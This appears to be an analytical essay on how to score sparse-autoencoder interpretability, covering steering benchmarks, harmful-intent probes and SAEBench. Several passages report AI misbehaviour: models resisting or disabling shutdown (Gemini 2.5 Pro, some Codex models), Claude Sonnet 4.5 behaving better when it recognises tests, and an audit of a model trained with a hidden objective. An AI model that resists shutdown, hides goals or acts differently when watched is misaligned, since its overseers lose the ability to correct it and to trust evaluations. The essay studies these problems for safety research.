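All the methods that use output or loss give more weight to behaviour that is common in their data. Suppose one feature is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it there shifts the output by 5 nats, an enormous change. Another is active on one token in ten, and removing it shifts the output by 0.001 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the first contributes 0.00005 nats and the second 0.0001, so the trivial feature counts twice as much in training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a chosen subset of the data. That would give rare behaviour more weight, but only if the researchers thought to include it.

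A measure can also stop working once people optimise it. Braun and colleagues considered this objection to end-to-end training and replied that explanations of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so researchers should optimise for that directly. This is reasonable for performance, but optimising for it may not preserve properties that the objective leaves out, such as whether the computation follows the same route through later layers.

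Importance-weighted scores could be gamed too. Suppose an SAE has ten features, each with an importance of 1 and an explanation that scores 0.3, so the weighted mean is 0.3. The SAE could add two easily described features that cancel each other out, as parts of the PC1 tiles already do unintentionally. Ablating only one of them would do a lot of damage, so each would appear important. If each had an apparent importance of 5 and an explanation score of 0.95, the weighted mean would rise to (10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.95)/20, or about 0.63, though nobody would understand the model any better.

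Ablating the pair together would change nothing, which would reveal the trick. VPD's penalty also discourages it, because neither piece can be scaled down on its own, so both would have to count as important.

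## Should explanations be judged by usefulness and safety relevance?

An importance-weighted score measures how well people can explain the parts a model depends on, but not whether the explanations are useful. Some researchers would rather judge explanations by how much they help with a practical task, such as changing a model's behaviour or detecting harmful requests. A related proposal would give the most weight to parts that could cause serious harm, even if those parts are rarely active.

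### Can people steer a model with its features?

Steering with a feature means strengthening it while the model writes, so that the feature's concept appears in the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with other ways to control Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four layers, they sampled 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE features, which a language model had written. Each method then had to push the model towards a concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F):

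steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a feature that makes the model repeat "baseball" and ignore the instruction earns nothing. In a separate detection test, each method had to distinguish passages that contained a concept from passages that didn't, including some that used a related word in another sense. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
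|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means asking a model in words. A difference in means is the average activation on passages with the concept minus the average on passages without it. Linear artificial tomography looks for the direction along which pairs of examples differ most.

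Choosing SAE features by their fit to labelled examples greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs. On this benchmark, how well a direction detected a concept was a poor guide to its effect on the output. Detection was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Wu and colleagues partly attribute the SAEs' poor steering to the published descriptions, which tend to focus on single tokens and miss abstract concepts. A feature with the wrong description can score 0 even if it steers well towards something else.

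In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better labels for features of Gemma-2-9B, matching the features with topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, the features steered the model about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though less well than prompting.

This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but not that a typical one does. For each forum, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, after excluding uncommon tags and features with little effect on the output. In a control, the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions, so the new labels can't explain all of the improvement. The LoRA figure also comes from the benchmark's original concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better on the tags, which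 are simpler, and LoRA might have too.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether explanation scores predict steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE's explanation score was a judge's accuracy on a detection test. They then compared every pair of SAEs:

rank correlation = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

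The correlation between explanation score and steering performance was about 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means the SAE with the higher explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, but slightly negative among those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how sharply the model favoured its top few next tokens. This more than doubled the average steering score for each model. They conclude that interpretability and usefulness are unrelated among such features, based on a correlation of −0.07 between explanation scores and the percentage improvement from selection. But explanation scores could fail to predict this improvement and still predict which SAE steers best after selection. For example, if selection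 raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, both improve by 100%, but the second still scores twice as high.

The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't test the averaging claim, which is about features within one model. Steering success also doesn't measure a feature's importance, since a feature the model rarely uses could be an excellent way to control it.

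### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They had expected SAEs to suit this task because they thought a classifier based on a few interpretable features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of request.

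Instead, a linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999 even on unfamiliar requests. No single SAE feature could fit the training data, but a classifier using about 20 features could. That classifier did well on requests similar to the training data but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

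The team also trained probes on the SAE's full reconstruction. Their AUROC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar requests and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that hardly mattered on data like the training set but mattered much more on other data. This result, from a task directly relevant to safety, supports the weighting claim.

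SAEs did help the team debug its data. Only the harmless set contained questions, and one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. Fixing such problems presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods gave similar results in searches for accidental correlations and poor-quality data. Subhash and Josh, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, add that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

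### Weighting explanations by frequency

Smith and colleagues also changed how they average explanation scores by weighting each feature by how often it is active. They justify this with a hypothetical SAE in which most features each respond to one two-token sequence and the few others do all the reconstruction. If such an SAE had 99,000 two-token features that scored 0.95 each and 1,000 others that scored 0.1 and were each active on half of all tokens, the plain mean would be 0.94. On a typical token, about 500 of the low-scoring features would be active and at most one of the two-token features, so the frequency-weighted mean would be only about 0.10.

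Real SAEs have a milder version of this problem. In two common designs, the team found features that were active on more than about 10% of tokens and often seemed uninterpretable. The usual sparsity penalty can't prevent this because it depends only on the average number of active features per token, so a few features can be active constantly if the rest are rare enough. An extra penalty on squared frequency removed most of these features but made reconstruction slightly worse. The frequency-weighted explanation score stayed the same or rose.

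If the most frequent features are also the most important, this is the negative relationship that the averaging claim requires. But frequency is only a rough measure of importance, since a feature could be active on half of all tokens and barely affect the output. Weighting by frequency also gives almost no weight to features that are rare but sometimes decisive.

### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

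In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made results on tasks the team's general standard for judging its work. Researchers would start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal. They would try the simplest methods first.

The team most regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in SAEs. Zero error would have been easy to interpret, but nobody could say what a lower, nonzero error implied about what an SAE could do. The team argues that even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer a model should be validated on tasks.

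The motivating example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The direction might also carry something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the misaligned behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but says that researchers need to check for it.

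### A benchmark on which training made SAEs look worse

Judging explanations by their performance on tasks only works if the task scores are reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited *SAEBench*, the main collection of such scores, and found serious faults in two of them.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears after researchers ablate the features most closely tied to gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the features most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. Both metrics use causal interventions and resemble tasks a safety team might want to do.

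Chanin saved copies of four SAEs throughout training and scored each one. When the tests ablated 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With the standard setting of ten features, the SCR score still fell for two of the four SAEs.

Chanin also made artificial activations from 16,384 known features to measure how well each of 35 SAEs recovered them. With ten features ablated, the rank correlation between recovery and the TPP score was −0.03. For the SCR score, it was 0.65 with ten features ablated and −0.64 with 500. An SAE built by hand from the true features, with a perfect recovery score, got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

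One possible reason is that a good SAE may keep the unwanted concept in one or two features, so ablating 500 would also remove hundreds of unrelated ones. A worse SAE that spread the concept across many features would need the larger ablation.

The best task-based score in the audit was a version of sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can classify text. It uses 113 datasets, whereas SCR and TPP use two each. With five features, a difference of more than about 0.008 between two SAEs is probably real. For TPP with 50 features, the threshold is 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

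In a harder comparison, Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures, the kind Google DeepMind's team had stopped relying on. A score that distinguishes the variants isn't necessarily relevant, but even a relevant task is no help in choosing between similar designs if its score mostly reflects the random seed.

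A usefulness score therefore needs its own checks. It should rise as an SAE trains and be highest for a known perfect answer, and researchers should compare it with the score of a method that doesn't use interpretability. SCR failed the first two checks, and the SAEs in the harmful-intent study failed the third.

### Rare but dangerous behaviour

None of these tasks settles how to weight many explanations in a single score. Average loss is a bad choice for safety because, as with training on the output, common behaviour outweighs rare behaviour. For example, ablating one unit might shift the model's predictions by 0.01 nats on 10% of tokens, while ablating another shifts them by 5 nats on one token in a million, which might begin a command to delete a company's backups. The first unit would count 200 times as much as the second (0.001 nats on average against 0.000005).

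An alternative is to weight each unit by probability times harm:

safety weight = Σ P(situation) × |change in the chance of the act when the unit is ablated| × harm of the act

The sum covers every situation and harmful act the researchers consider. The formula uses the absolute change because a unit that suppresses harmful acts matters as much as one that promotes them.

The two units' weights can be compared by setting the harm of one slightly worse answer to 1. The first unit affects 10% of responses and changes the chance of a slightly worse answer by one percentage point, so its weight is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001. The second matters in one response in a million, where ablating it cuts the chance of deleting the backups from 90% to 10%, so its weight is 0.000001 × 0.8 × the harm of deleting the backups. The weights are equal if deleting the backups is 1,250 times as harmful as a slightly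 worse answer. Anyone who thinks it is clearly more harmful than that can rank the second unit higher without estimating the exact harm.

The other quantities are harder to estimate. If a situation never appears in n independent samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100,000 test conversations without an example, the rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the rate assumed above. A model that recognises tests may also behave differently in them, as Sonnet 4.5 did. And researchers can't measure how a unit affects an act without inputs that might lead the model to perform it.

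Even with good estimates, one or two units could dominate the weighted mean, as super weights could, and explanation scores for single units are unstable. A more informative report would list each harmful act the researchers considered, the units that most affect it, and how well people can explain those units.

An incomplete method can still be useful even when behaviour is rare. In Wiblin's summary of his interview with Nanda, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be valuable, provided other techniques fill the gaps. The method's value depends on which concepts it misses. Suppose a dangerous plan uses one concept five times. If the method has an independent 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of detecting the concept each time, it misses all five uses in about one plan in 4,000. If it always misses the same 10% of concepts, it misses all five in about one plan in ten. SAEs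 are closer to the second case, because the concepts they lack tend to be rare in their training data.

### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing exercises avoid some of this guesswork because their designers know the right answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, and other researchers tried to find out what it was. Google DeepMind cites this as a proxy task that actually tests understanding.

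It also points out a weakness, which is that the investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents obviously concerned the hidden objective, so some successful approaches amounted to an elaborate semantic search (searching text by meaning). Plain semantic search was a good baseline for the task. An auditor who finds the objective with SAE features may therefore be benefiting mostly from the documents. Later audits of a similar model fit this explanation, because an SAE helped only if its training data had included such documents. A natural language autoencoder, however, succeeded without them.

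Success using the training documents still matters to a company that audits its own model, since it has the training data. It is much weaker evidence that an outside auditor could find an objective that no document describes. A fairer exercise would give every team the same access and time, assign the tools at random, and include ordinary models with no hidden objective, which are needed to measure how often a tool raises a false alarm.

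Simple methods can also explain behaviour that researchers didn't plant. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The researchers never had to examine its activations. The fix may not work for every model, since Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

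In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results for SAEs by arguing that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Researchers specify the concept in advance for steering and harmful-intent detection, but not for an audit. The distinction fits most of the results here, but baselines also do well at auditing and debugging datasets, which suggests that SAEs' advantage in discovery is smaller than it first appears.

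### Does anyone know in advance what is relevant?

Weighting by safety relevance assumes that researchers can list the dangers. If they leave one out, the parts of the network responsible for it get no weight. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's proposal argued more broadly that the most important scientific advances rarely had a clear practical purpose beforehand, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories.

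The team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important insights, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it thinks more researchers already do curiosity-driven work than the results justify. As a compromise, it suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the finding. For example, researchers using SAEs to study false answers found features that seemed to track whether the model had information about a person or thing. They then showed that strengthening these features could make the model produce a made-up answer or a statement that it didn't know. If the researchers had started from a list of relevant concepts, they might well have missed these features.

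Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 work, finds tasks useful as a final check but less useful during the research. Some numbers also make bad targets. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, the researchers wanted to know the true rate of misbehaviour, so choosing a direction because it raised that rate would have defeated the purpose.

### Does the label mark the mechanism?

Another objection is that a feature labelled "deception" may not be what makes a model deceive. The feature might respond to stories about liars, or only to open admissions of lying. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss any model that lies without announcing it.

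Labels can also depend on which dataset researchers use. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated one neuron had a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when the researchers used a different dataset. A safety-weighted score that relied on such labels would give a lot of weight to units that only sound dangerous.

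Interventions are a better test than labels, but the choice of outcome matters. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet did not bring out the misbehaviour. Only the misbehaviour distinguished the directions, so researchers who looked only at what the model said would have concluded that all of them removed its awareness of testing.

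### Do task scores crowd out understanding?

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh treats understanding a model and improving a metric as separate goals. Researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work, but must compete on metrics with people who don't. Over time, the work that beats the baseline survives, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Yogesh argues that natural language autoencoders may fail at both goals. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may include thoughts that the model didn't have.

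Google DeepMind replies that a task can consist of testing a prediction. One project it supervised tested the hypothesis that training a model to reason mainly teaches it when to use abilities it already has, such as going back to correct a mistake. The researchers let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is both a task result and evidence for the hypothesis. The reply is convincing when a hypothesis makes a prediction that simpler explanations don't, but it is less helpful for research that hasn't yet produced a hypothesis.

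Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic defend that kind of research in an essay on qualitative work. They argue that researchers are still working out the goals of interpretability, so they need room to explore without benchmarks, fixed metrics or settled rules about what counts as a result. The risk is that attention then goes to groups that are already well known, because a newcomer with a better idea has no shared test on which to prove it. Their argument is a good reason not to demand a score from every study, but it isn't a defense of scores that researchers have already published as measures of progress.

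### Is the whole programme misguided?

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the programme more broadly. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. Any short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to the field's record, including a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that took months to find the parts involved in one task. Those parts worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly.

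The point about unusual cases is their strongest, and it applies to any average over ordinary text, including loss recovered and frequency-weighted explanation scores. The argument from compression is weaker because it counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, and most safety questions are narrower. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers needed to know whether a good test result was genuine, and they made progress despite a very incomplete understanding of the model.

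Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. They credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack. The Sonnet 4.5 result also favours it, since the researchers used a direction in the model's activations rather than tracing a circuit. But representation engineering has to meet the same standard as SAEs. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one of its early methods, linear artificial tomography, was slightly better than SAE features with published descriptions at detecting concepts and slightly worse at steering. It was far behind prompting at both.
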